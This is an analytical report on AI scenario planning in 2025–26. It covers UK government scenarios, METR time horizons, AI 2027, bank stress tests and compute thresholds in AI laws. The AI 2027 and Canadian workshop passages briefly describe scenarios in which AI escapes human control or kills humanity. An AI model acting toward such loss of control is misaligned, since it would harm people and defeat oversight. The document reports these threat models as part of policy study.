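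The scenarios also leave out any intervention by the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies against them. This is sensible, and pandemic planners calculated deaths assuming no response for the same reason. The exclusion isn't complete, though, because in Augmented Growth the Five Eyes intelligence allies, which include the UK, have agreed on international safety standards.

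AI progress continues in every scenario, because even the lowest capability score, 1, means systems substantially better than today's. The office's first key finding, that "AI capabilities will continue to increase", therefore follows from how the scale is defined. The office warns against reading its findings as predictions, but some of them are hard to read any other way. For example, it expects AI to become the main source of UK productivity growth, which seems at odds with the "minimal economic uplift" of the Slow Burn scenario.

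Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, hopes departments will use the scenarios as a "shared baseline", by which she means a common starting point. In policy analysis, however, a baseline is usually a single future, so five scenarios without probabilities can't serve as one. An official who needs a baseline for a business case will have to pick one of the five with no guidance in the set on which to choose.

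### From the first set to the second

The 2023 set came out only in April 2025. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* explains that it also left out government interventions so that officials could test new ideas. The policy database Digital Policy Alert could give a different impression, because its entry, *Government Office for Science published AI 2030 Scenarios report*, classes the document as guidelines and lists it under design and testing standards, with "recommendations" on governance structures. That classification may fit some of the report's discussion, but the entry's summary doesn't mention that the scenarios leave out government interventions.

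The office has since changed several scores:

| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption falls from 2 to 1 |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
| AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Security falls from 4 to 1, and cooperation from 2 to 1 |
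| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | Augmented Growth, a new and more hopeful scenario, takes its place |

The old and new scores aren't directly comparable. The office lowered the "Wild West" scenario's capability score to show that it now represents a slowdown. The office also defines both ends of the scale relative to what AI can already do, so a 1 in the 2026 set may describe a more capable system than a 3 in the older one. A department that copied "capability 3" into a plan in 2025 would need to read the new narrative as well as update the number. It would also need to check which part of the new report it copies from, because "Slow Burn" scores 3 for access in the narrative and 2 in an annex.

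### What departments have done with them

According to the office, departments across government have used the scenarios to test policies. Thirteen government departments and bodies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, took part in workshops for the new set. The report describes in detail only how the Department of Health and Social Care used the scenarios.

The health department chose the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each one further into the future. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, AI companies and others about the risks and opportunities. It left out the two scenarios in which progress slows because it treated high AI capability "as a baseline assumption rather than a variable". It reasoned that the strategic question for health is how the UK deploys and benefits from advanced AI, rather than whether such AI will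 exist.

Considering only scenarios in which AI becomes highly capable is a reasonable way to find weaknesses in a health system that has to cope with such AI, but a poor way to decide how much to spend. Suppose a hospital system costs £100 million, saves £300 million if AI becomes highly capable by 2030, and saves nothing otherwise. It pays for itself in all three of the department's scenarios, because they all assume highly capable AI by then. But on average it is worth buying only if the chance of highly capable AI by 2030 is above one in three, and the department has removed the scenarios that would prompt anyone to estimate that chance.

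The department's exercise produced refined scenarios and a way to test its strategies. The published account does not link the exercise to a budget, a staffing target or a contract. The scenarios have reached the adoption stage in the sequence from construction to revision, and one condition has already become an assumption. However, there is no public evidence of a commitment that would be hard to reverse.

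### A threshold that Anthropic had not confirmed

To show how fast AI has advanced, the Government Office for Science writes that AI systems crossed "critical thresholds in 2025" and were found to "substantially increase the risk of severe misuse". Its source is an announcement by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy requires them when a model can significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or when the company cannot yet show that the model is far enough below that level. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards. The longer *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them "a precautionary measure" and allows for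 a return to the earlier standard if further tests show that the model doesn't need them.

The decision to add safeguards was therefore more like a planning figure than a measurement. As with the hospital beds, a company that considers missing safeguards nine times as bad as unnecessary ones should add them once the chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 10%. Outsiders can infer from the safeguards that the company thought the risk was worth guarding against, but not that it thought the model had probably crossed the threshold.

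The office's second quotation closely resembles Anthropic's 2023 definition of ASL-3, which covered systems that "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse". That definition may have been treated as a finding about a model. Others took a similar shortcut. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the company describing the step as "precautionary and provisional", but also describes Opus 4 as "reaching ASL-3".

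Anthropic had reason for concern. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers thought it behaved differently from any model they had examined. The office could accurately have written that in 2025 a developer could no longer rule out that its model had crossed a threshold. The mistake has little effect on the scenarios, because the sentence is background and isn't used to set any score. It would matter more if another department cited the office as evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

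### METR's time horizons

The office's other striking evidence comes from METR, an American non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out tasks on their own. METR gives a model more than 200 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵝ)

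Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the AI can work unattended. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in much less time.

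The same curve gives a shorter time horizon when a user needs the model to succeed more often. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, an illustrative value, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 70 minutes. The right horizon for planning depends on how serious a failure would be, as the right number of hospital beds did.

The Government Office for Science reports that the 50% horizon of leading models rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The second date fits METR's record of adding Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also gives about 12 hours for that model.

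The first date is harder to check. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 3.6 minutes for a version from that November, but it has no value for a model released in March 2024. The office may have written the wrong year, or it may have meant the best model available at the time. METR's older estimates, copied in *AI Doubling Rate*, an online course page, put Claude 3 Opus, which came out in March 2024, at 6.4 minutes.

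The growth rate depends on the starting year. An increase from 4 minutes to 12 hours is 180-fold, or about 7.5 doublings. If the rise began in March 2024, the horizon doubled about every three months. If it began a year earlier, each doubling took a little under five months. Both rates are close to METR's trends, which have doubling times of 89 days since 2024 and 131 days since 2023. But elsewhere in the report, the office says the horizon doubles about every seven months. METR found that rate for the whole period since 2019, and its January update left it unchanged at 196 days. At that rate, the rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours would have taken about four years.

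The choice of rate matters much more for 2030. The table extends each rate from 12 hours in February 2026, counting a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

| Doubling time | Period over which METR measured it | When the horizon reaches a working month | Horizon at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Since 2019 | Early 2028 | About 3 working years |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | Mid-2027 | About 70 working years |
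| 89 days | Since 2024 | Early 2027 | About 6,000 working years |

The last figure, 6,000 years, has no practical meaning because no one can time a person on a task that long. Either the trend will slow or the measure will stop being useful long before then. The measure is already near its limit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models complete most of them. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

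Even values below that limit are rough. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 170 to 729. It had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. Changing the set of tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made progress look faster. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), most reasonable changes to the statistical method would lower the recent 50% horizons, but the choice of tasks matters more.

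The office handled these limits better than most institutions that borrow a figure. Right after the 12-hour figure, it notes that the benchmark covers particular tasks at partial reliability and doesn't imply the same autonomy in real work. It repeats the point in its list of limitations and states that the scenarios are "not a simple extrapolation from any single benchmark". The narratives are consistent with that. In the scenarios where progress "continues", AI in 2030 can complete tasks that take a person "a month or longer". All three METR trends would reach that level by early 2028, so anyone who assumes that "continues" means an unchanged METR trend will expect far more of AI in 2030 than the narrative describes.

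The office is less careful when it adds that there are early signs of a rise to "weeks-long tasks", citing METR and a coding test by Epoch AI. METR's tasks can't reliably measure a horizon of even one working week. Epoch AI's test may show that AI can do some coding projects of that length, but succeeding on a few long projects is different from succeeding 50% of the time across a broad set of tasks.

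### AI 2027 and its readers

*AI 2027* attracted senior readers although no government commissioned it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. In their detailed scenario of the next few years, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and speeds up AI research, and AI far beyond human ability exists by the end of that year. The story then splits into one ending in which AI kills humanity and another in which people slow AI development and keep control.

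AI 2027 presented its scenario as a best guess at what might happen, so it was closer to a forecast than the British scenarios are. But the year in its title was only the most likely single year. Its authors' medians, the dates by which they gave such AI an even chance of arriving, were later. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of arrival is 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the remaining 43% for later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that the AI won't arrive that year, and the median is 2030.

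Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause. He took the scenario seriously enough to discuss it, but gave no sign that the government had adopted its dates.

That November, Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his estimate was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic, quickly responded with *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, in which he complained that the United States had built its "entire national policy" on an idea without sound analysis behind it. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was also angry and felt misled.

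Marcus correctly warned in 2025 that the future was very unlikely to go exactly as the scenario described, but this is true of any detailed scenario. If a scenario has 20 steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all of them happen is about 1%. The same objection applies to Slow Burn. The objection doesn't show that the scenario is wrong about the general direction or speed.

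Marcus also overstated the revision. He wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, would probably not arrive this decade. An estimate of around 2030 implies something closer to an even chance. Marcus himself claimed without qualification that AGI will not arrive during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their dates earlier again.

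The claim about national policy has the least support. Marcus points out that many of the scenario's talking points resonated in Washington, but he doesn't cite a budget, order or regulation that depends on 2027. US policy moved towards faster growth with less regulation, while *AI 2027* warned about the dangers of a race. American officials may have accepted the race with China and ignored the warning, as Vance's answer suggests. But the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, so the government did not need the scenario to see China as a rival.

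Officials are planning on a scenario if changing the scenario would change their decisions. By that test, American and Taiwanese forces are planning on 2027 as the date to be ready against China. The public record shows only that officials have read *AI 2027* and argued about it.

### The Canadian and OECD scenarios

Canada's government took up AI scenarios through its national security work. On 26 March 2025, a week before *AI 2027* appeared, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted a workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives attended. The think tank later published a summary by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, *AI National Security Scenarios*.

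The workshop started from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. It considered five scenarios for 2030. In the mildest, AI progress stalls near its present level and AI becomes easier to control. In the second, AI is advanced but still short of AGI, and society becomes fragile as people hand more decisions to it. The other three involve artificial superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. In one, several rivals control such systems, in another a single actor does, and in the last nobody does.

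The organisers chose these scenarios to draw attention to neglected risks and asked participants to consider "What if they occurred?", so the inclusion of superintelligence in three of them does not indicate how likely it is. The summary is less neutral about likelihood. In it, Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a stall unlikely at current rates of progress and stress that superintelligence could be as little as one or two years away, but they give no comparable judgement of how likely the fastest path is.

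Cass-Beggs and da Mota mainly recommend that governments start preparing for the possibility that AGI or superintelligence arrives within five years. They don't claim that either is likely by then, only that being unprepared would be imprudent. This is a good argument for cheap measures such as training officials and writing contingency plans. They also recommend preventing anyone in the world from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. Such a ban could delay medical and economic benefits, so a government considering it would need some estimate of the probabilities, which the scenarios don't include. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the report as a starting point, and its opinions are their own, not the Canadian government's.

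*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a 2026 paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes scenarios ranging from stalled to accelerating progress. The OECD and Canadian scenarios both include a future in which AI hardly improves, but the British ones do not. A department that used only the British scenarios would not test the risk of signing a ten-year contract for improvements that don't arrive.

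The three projects overlap too much to count as independent support for one another. The British report lists the OECD paper among its sources, and the paper's lead author, Hamish Hobbs, gave the British team outside advice or review. Cass-Beggs used to run strategic foresight at the OECD, and his report with da Mota cites both the OECD paper and *AI 2027* as examples of scenario work. Borrowing methods does no harm, as when CFG, a European think tank, took ideas for its AI scenarios from a RAND study of emerging technology and from Shell's energy scenarios.

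### Planning too early and too late

In a follow-up self-assessment, *AI 2027* estimated that progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to nearer 75%. If progress stayed at 65% of that pace from April 2025, AI would surpass the best programmers in early 2028 instead of March 2027, and superintelligence would arrive in spring 2029 instead of late 2027. At 75%, the dates would be late 2027 and autumn 2028. These delays range from about eight months to a year and a half, but the calculation is crude, because in the scenario AI increasingly speeds up its own development, and progress in 2025 can't show whether that will happen.

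Forecasters have also greatly underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave an 8.6% chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 2.3%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The institute found that both groups had also underestimated progress on the tournament's other AI benchmarks. These were mostly tests with clear answers, so the results are weaker evidence that forecasters underestimate AI's effects on hospitals or schools.

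*I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a more recent example. It reports a median guess of 24 hours for the best 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that the horizon would be below about 15 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. The author did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them.

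The errors go both ways, so shifting everyone's date by a few years won't correct them. Departments also differ in how much they lose by being early or late. Suppose they use the invented probabilities above, with 20% for 2027 and a median of 2030. A cyber-defence agency that considers being late nine times as bad as being early can accept only a 10% chance of being late, so it needs to be ready by the start of 2027. An education department that considers both errors equally bad can aim for the start of 2030.

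Revisions affect the two departments differently. Suppose new evidence lowers the chance of arrival by 2027 from 20% to 12% and moves the median back by two years. The education department should postpone its plans, but the cyber agency should keep its date because a 12% chance of being late is still more than it can accept. Krishnan's irritation at a moving date makes sense for someone who used it as a forecast, though an agency preparing for an early arrival would have had much less reason to complain.

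The Government Office for Science advises departments to ask what measurements would show which scenario they are moving towards. METR's time horizon was an obvious choice while it could distinguish one new model from the next, but it is now unreliable above 16 hours, so a department needs signposts from its own work. A health department could track how often clinicians correct an AI system's discharge summaries. In the Slow Burn scenario, AI still needs intermittent human help in 2030. If corrections became rare well before then, the department would have evidence against that scenario without waiting for longer tests.

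## AI job-loss and market-crash scenarios in economic planning

The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes the labour market with scores, such as 4 out of 5 for job displacement. A model of bank losses cannot use such a score, so economic planners need figures such as an unemployment rate or a percentage fall in share prices. In 2026 official institutions produced figures of this kind for one AI shock, a collapse in the value of AI companies. They also discussed mass job losses and ran exercises on them, but no test that the Bank of England had published by late November started from AI replacing workers.

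### Citrini's imagined 2028

The job-loss scenario that drew the most attention on Wall Street came from Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm. *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 February, is written as a memo dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. Citrini calls it "a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface.

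In the scenario, companies find that they can write their own software with AI, so they negotiate cheaper subscriptions or cancel them. Software firms then cut staff and spend part of the savings on AI, and other employers of office workers do the same. One imagined company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million. Laid-off workers take lower-paid jobs and spend less. Companies that sell to them earn less, so they replace more staff with AI.

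Financial losses make the slump worse. Software companies default on their loans, and life insurers that hold those loans lose money. Investors then begin to doubt the $13 trillion US mortgage market, because many borrowers no longer earn the salaries that lenders relied on.

Citrini describes the cycle of layoffs and lost spending as having "no natural brake". Whether it has one depends on the size of each round. Suppose every 1% of white-collar jobs lost leads to a further loss of r%. If r is below 1, an initial loss of 2% eventually grows to

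2% / (1 − r).

If each round of job losses is r times the size of the last, an initial 2% loss grows to a total of 4% when r is 0.5 and 10% when r is 0.8. The total grows without limit only if r reaches 1. Citrini estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would reduce discretionary spending by 3–4%, but it doesn't estimate how many more jobs would then disappear, so readers can't work out r. However, if AI kept improving, it would also cause new first-round losses every year, and these could add up to mass unemployment even with a small r.

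The essay came out on a Sunday, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell by more than 1% on Monday. Niquette and Shirley (2026) attribute the fall in technology shares to the essay and report that the index recovered the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) says only that the essay may have partly caused the dip. A small fall that reverses within a day is weak evidence that investors believed the scenario.

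Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called Citrini's essay "an interesting piece of science fiction" that violates basic economic accounting. In the national accounts, everything an economy produces is also somebody's income. Yared therefore argued that AI will either raise production, income and spending together or fail to deliver on its promise. The trading firm Citadel Securities also accused Citrini of ignoring macroeconomic fundamentals (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

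The accounting objection is strongest against "Ghost GDP", Citrini's term for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Companies would soon stop making things that nobody bought. The extra $15 million that the imagined company spends on AI becomes income for its suppliers, and the $15 million it saves becomes profit.

But the accounts don't determine how much of their income people spend. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each dollar of pay, and shareholders spend 40 cents of each dollar of profit. Moving a dollar from pay to profit then cuts consumer spending by 50 cents. Production falls unless investment, exports or government spending fill the gap. Citrini's scenario includes a recession by mid-2027. Yared's objection shows that the scenario depends on an assumption of weak spending, but doesn't refute that assumption.

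### The Bank of England's scenarios

On 5 March, Bloomberg Law's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported that the Bank planned to war-game a full AI shock amid fears of vast job losses. An unnamed source said the Bank would consider adding the results to its stress tests to capture a surge in loan defaults. The article linked the growing concern to a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The plan became public eleven days after Citrini's essay, but the timing doesn't show that the essay prompted it.

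The Bank confirmed some of this work in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, which had accused it of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, reports that Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden rejected the charge and said the Bank was running scenario analysis and simulations. The testing she described concerned herding, in which AI trading agents react alike and make a market sell-off worse, and which could happen without any job losses from AI.

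In June, the Bank of England issued its *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) for an exercise on how banks and investment funds would respond to a crisis in private markets, where companies borrow and raise money away from public exchanges. In the scenario, geopolitical conflict disrupts trade and causes a shortage of technology hardware. UK output falls by 4%, inflation and the Bank's interest rate both peak at 7%, and unemployment reaches 7.5%. The Bank states that the scenario is hypothetical and not a forecast.

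AI is only a secondary factor in this scenario. Investors value weaker software companies less because they expect AI to take business from them. Meanwhile, expensive energy and scarce hardware slow the development of new models, and the productivity gains from AI come late. People lose their jobs because of a recession that AI did not start, and faster progress in AI would have helped the recovery.

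The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* examined a crash in AI shares. In a scenario by Bank staff, investors lower their expectations of AI's productivity and profits, and US share prices fall by 45% over six quarters. The extra interest companies pay over safer borrowers rises by 3.5 percentage points. UK GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points, about half of it because of more expensive credit and 36% because of lower share prices.

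The Bank concluded that its 2024 and 2025 bank stress tests had already covered economic damage on this scale and UK banks had withstood them. In the staff scenario, however, the markets for US and British government debt kept working well. The Bank warned that the consequences could have been greater if those markets had come under pressure. It also left AI's effects on the labour market to later work.

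| Scenario | What happens to AI | Fall in share prices | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citrini Research, February | It works better than expected and replaces office workers | 38% (US) | 10.2% (US) |
| Bank of England, June | Shortages and energy costs slow its development | 35% (UK) | 7.5% (UK) |
| Bank of England, July | Investors expect less productivity and profit from it | 45% (US) | No figure |

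Share prices fall by similar amounts in Citrini's scenario and the Bank's, but the assumptions about AI are opposite. In Citrini's 2028, chipmakers report record revenues while the rest of the economy shrinks, whereas AI companies are among the losers in the Bank's scenarios. A lender with most of its money in data centres might therefore do well in Citrini's crisis and badly in the Bank's. Evidence that a bank could survive a crash in AI shares doesn't show that it could survive a downturn caused by successful AI.

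Formal tests have included high unemployment from causes other than AI. According to BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*, the 2025 test assumed that unemployment would double, house prices would plummet and the economy would shrink by 5%. But a bank's losses depend on which borrowers lose their jobs as well as how many. Suppose 100 borrowers become unemployed, and that high earners owe £400,000 each while the others owe £150,000. If 20 of the 100 are high earners, the group owes £20 million. If 80 are, it owes £35 million. High earners usually have more savings, so fewer of them might default. A test of AI job losses would have to estimate how much the unemployed borrowers owe, how many of them would default and how long they would stay out of work.

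Bank staff have started to look for such losses in the data. The Straits Times' *AI is boosting UK productivity and harming jobs, says Bank of England* reports that vacancies in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 15% over three years, compared with 6% in the least exposed jobs. Vacancies fell where AI can do little of the work, so something else was probably reducing them too. A shortage of new openings can hurt young applicants long before it raises the unemployment rate that a stress test uses.

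AI shares fell sharply in July, which was a partial test of the crash scenario. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* reports the Bank of England's finding that investors made the fall worse by unwinding stretched positions, but that the trouble did not spread to core markets. A larger fall could still spread. The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that increasingly complex and circular financing of AI was making stress more likely to spread from one part of the system to another.

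AI turmoil is one option for the Bank of England's next system-wide exercise, but the Bank has made no decision, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. The Bank has decided to include advanced AI in its 2027 test of operational resilience, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). That test examines how financial institutions would cope with sophisticated cyber attacks and disrupted services, so it won't show what would happen if their customers lost their jobs.

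The gap matters because stress tests inform decisions about how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. The Bank announced lower requirements in December 2025, after banks had passed that year's test. In November 2026 it set out plans to reduce them for more domestically focused lenders. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that, on the same day, Deputy Governor Katharine Braddick called resilience to worsening sentiment about AI a top priority. Officials made both decisions without a test of AI job losses, though nothing published shows that such a test would have changed either one.

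### The IMF's simulation and its bank test

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has also treated job losses and market crashes separately. In December 2025 it held a closed two-day simulation in Washington, according to the Russian news site The Insider, which cites a Bloomberg report. About 50 experts, including people from Google DeepMind, RAND and the US Federal Reserve Board, worked in six groups.

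Participants considered two scenarios, both of which assume that AI matches human experts within five years. In the first, public resistance and regulation slow its spread. In the second, a few technology giants control AI that does a wide range of work with little human involvement. Participants concluded that the most realistic doomsday scenario was the erosion of income tax. Governments would collect less from workers just as they had to spend more on benefits and retraining. Countries that buy AI services instead of producing them would suffer most, which in this scenario means every country except the United States and China.

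Both scenarios assume expert-level AI within five years, so the exercise could not test whether AI will reach that level by then. The loss of income tax was called "most realistic" in comparison with other disasters, such as killer robots, and may still be unlikely. The exercise was more useful for showing how hard the lost revenue would be to replace. The Insider cites an estimate by the economist Lee Lockwood that replacing US income taxes would require a consumption tax of about 33%. A tax on the use of AI might need an agreement between the United States and China.

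In April the IMF's deputy managing director, Bo Li, advised governments "not to lock your policy into one view" about how capable AI will be or how fast it will spread. News Ghana reports that he described two scenarios the IMF had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and others, one with gradual and uneven adoption and one with a faster rollout. He wanted policies with high option value, which let governments change course. He also called some of the risks "tail for now", so he was not presenting the faster scenario as the expected one.

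The IMF's October 2026 stress test did produce official numbers. According to the Greek news site Newmoney, which also relays Bloomberg, the test simulated three years of geopolitical tension, fragmented trade and energy shortages. In this scenario, government bond yields rose sharply, growth slowed and investors marked down AI companies. By the end, 110 banks holding 22% of global bank assets had core capital below 7%, the IMF's threshold for weak banks. Asian banks outside China lost the most capital, followed by European ones. Strong profits protected most North American banks, but a group with large exposures to investment funds and other non-bank lenders did much worse.

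A year earlier the figures were 88 banks and 18% of assets. The IMF changes the scenario each year to reflect the main risks at the time, so the increase doesn't prove that banks have become weaker. If a bank starts both tests with a capital ratio of 11%, and last year's scenario lowers it by 3.5 points and this year's by 4.5, the bank ends at 7.5% in the first test and 6.5% in the second. It now counts as "weak" although its own finances are unchanged. The test also combined falling AI valuations with several other shocks, so 22% is not an estimate of the damage from an AI crash.

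The European Central Bank has also covered AI in its financial stability publications. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) discusses the spread of AI through finance and the wider economy. It is a special feature, a format that central banks use for analysis and not for setting the scenarios that banks must pass.

### What RAND's players could and could not show

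RAND ran 26 games about AI crises between April 2025 and May 2026. A typical game took two hours and had between 10 and 16 players. They came from the United States, Europe and Asia, and included AI policy experts, people who had served in government, and leaders from companies and civil society. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that players in nearly every game warned that artificial general intelligence could displace workers faster than retraining programmes and unemployment systems could respond. They also worried about falling income tax revenue and about AI companies becoming as powerful as governments.

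The games used RAND's "Day After" method, in which the organisers present a plausible crisis and ask players to reason through the response. The players' agreement therefore says nothing about how likely the crisis is. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a crisis should change as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(players agree, if a crisis is likely) / P(players agree, if a crisis is unlikely).

RAND, which calls AGI hypothetical, would present the same crisis whether or not mass displacement was coming, and the players would probably give the same warnings. If so, the warnings are equally likely either way and don't change the odds. Someone who gave mass displacement a 5% chance before reading about the games should still give it 5% afterwards, even if RAND had run 260 games instead of 26.

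The agreement is better evidence on the narrower question of whether existing safety nets would cope if displacement were that fast, because former officials know how long a benefits office takes to process new claims. But all 26 groups worked from only two scenarios. People from RAND also took part in the IMF's simulation, so the shared concern about income tax is not independent confirmation.

RAND recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising emergency spending in advance, with the spending to start only if displacement crosses a set threshold. This kind of policy fits Li's advice. If preparing such a scheme cost $100 million and the scheme would prevent $5 billion of harm in a crisis, it would be worth having if the chance of a crisis were above 2%, so governments could agree on it while disagreeing widely about AI. They would need to be much more confident that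 a crisis was coming to justify paying the benefits now.

### AI in the UK's fiscal projections

The OBR, the UK's fiscal forecaster, has to make assumptions about productivity and pay over 50 years, whether or not it mentions AI. In its July 2026 baseline, productivity grows by 1.4% a year on average. Income tax and National Insurance, a tax mainly on earnings, stay at about 18.5% of GDP, so the baseline includes no collapse in taxes on work. The OBR discusses in a separate box how AI might affect tax receipts and labour's share of national income, and it describes its long-term scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts.

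Citrini's scenario gives a rough idea of the revenue loss that the baseline leaves out. In it, labour's share of US GDP falls from 56% to 46%, a drop of about 18%. If the same happened in the UK, and income tax and National Insurance fell in proportion, the government would lose revenue worth about 3.3% of GDP a year. That is three times the long-term revenue loss the OBR expects from the move to net zero emissions. The loss could be smaller, because pensioners and investors also pay income tax and higher profits would bring in more corporation tax. It could also be larger, because the high earners whom Citrini expects to lose their jobs pay tax at higher rates.

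AI might also reduce what the government has to spend. In the OBR's baseline, health spending rises to 13% of GDP by 2075–76, partly because productivity grows more slowly in health care than in the rest of the economy. In an alternative scenario without these extra cost pressures, which the OBR says could result from new technology or persistent cost control, spending reaches only about 9%. The difference of 4% of GDP is larger than the lost tax in the calculation above. However, it builds up over half a century, while Citrini's fall in pay takes about four years.

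## Scenario figures in AI laws and company safety policies

The OBR can revise its assumptions about AI in its next report, but a law takes longer to change and needs numbers that make clear which companies it covers. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have used amounts of computing power for this, and American states have defined catastrophe by numbers of casualties and dollars of damage. AI companies have written their own thresholds for the capabilities at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Few of these figures came with a published calculation.

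### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

A computer that trains an AI model carries out an enormous number of additions and multiplications. For most language models the total is roughly

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that work on each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces of text in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion pieces of text, so C is about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

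President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁶ in about 29 days and 10²⁵ in about three.

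Developers who use more computing power generally get more capable models, which can do more harm. They also know roughly how much they will use before they begin, whereas nobody can test the hacking skills of a model that doesn't exist yet. After vetoing SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned a study of the options, published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Bommasani, Singer and colleagues thought training compute might be the "most attractive option" for policymakers, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). But in their report they also agreed with other researchers that no single measure is adequate.

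None of the three values came from a published estimate of how dangerous a model becomes at that level. In 2023, 10²⁶ was above the training compute of any known model. The European Commission explained that 10²⁵ covered the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, cited the cost, since companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train at this scale. The thresholds therefore separate the largest developers from the rest.

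| Rule | Operations | Stated reason for the value | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ | None in the order | The commerce secretary could, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | It caught the most advanced models of 2023 | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developers at this scale have large budgets | The state legislature |

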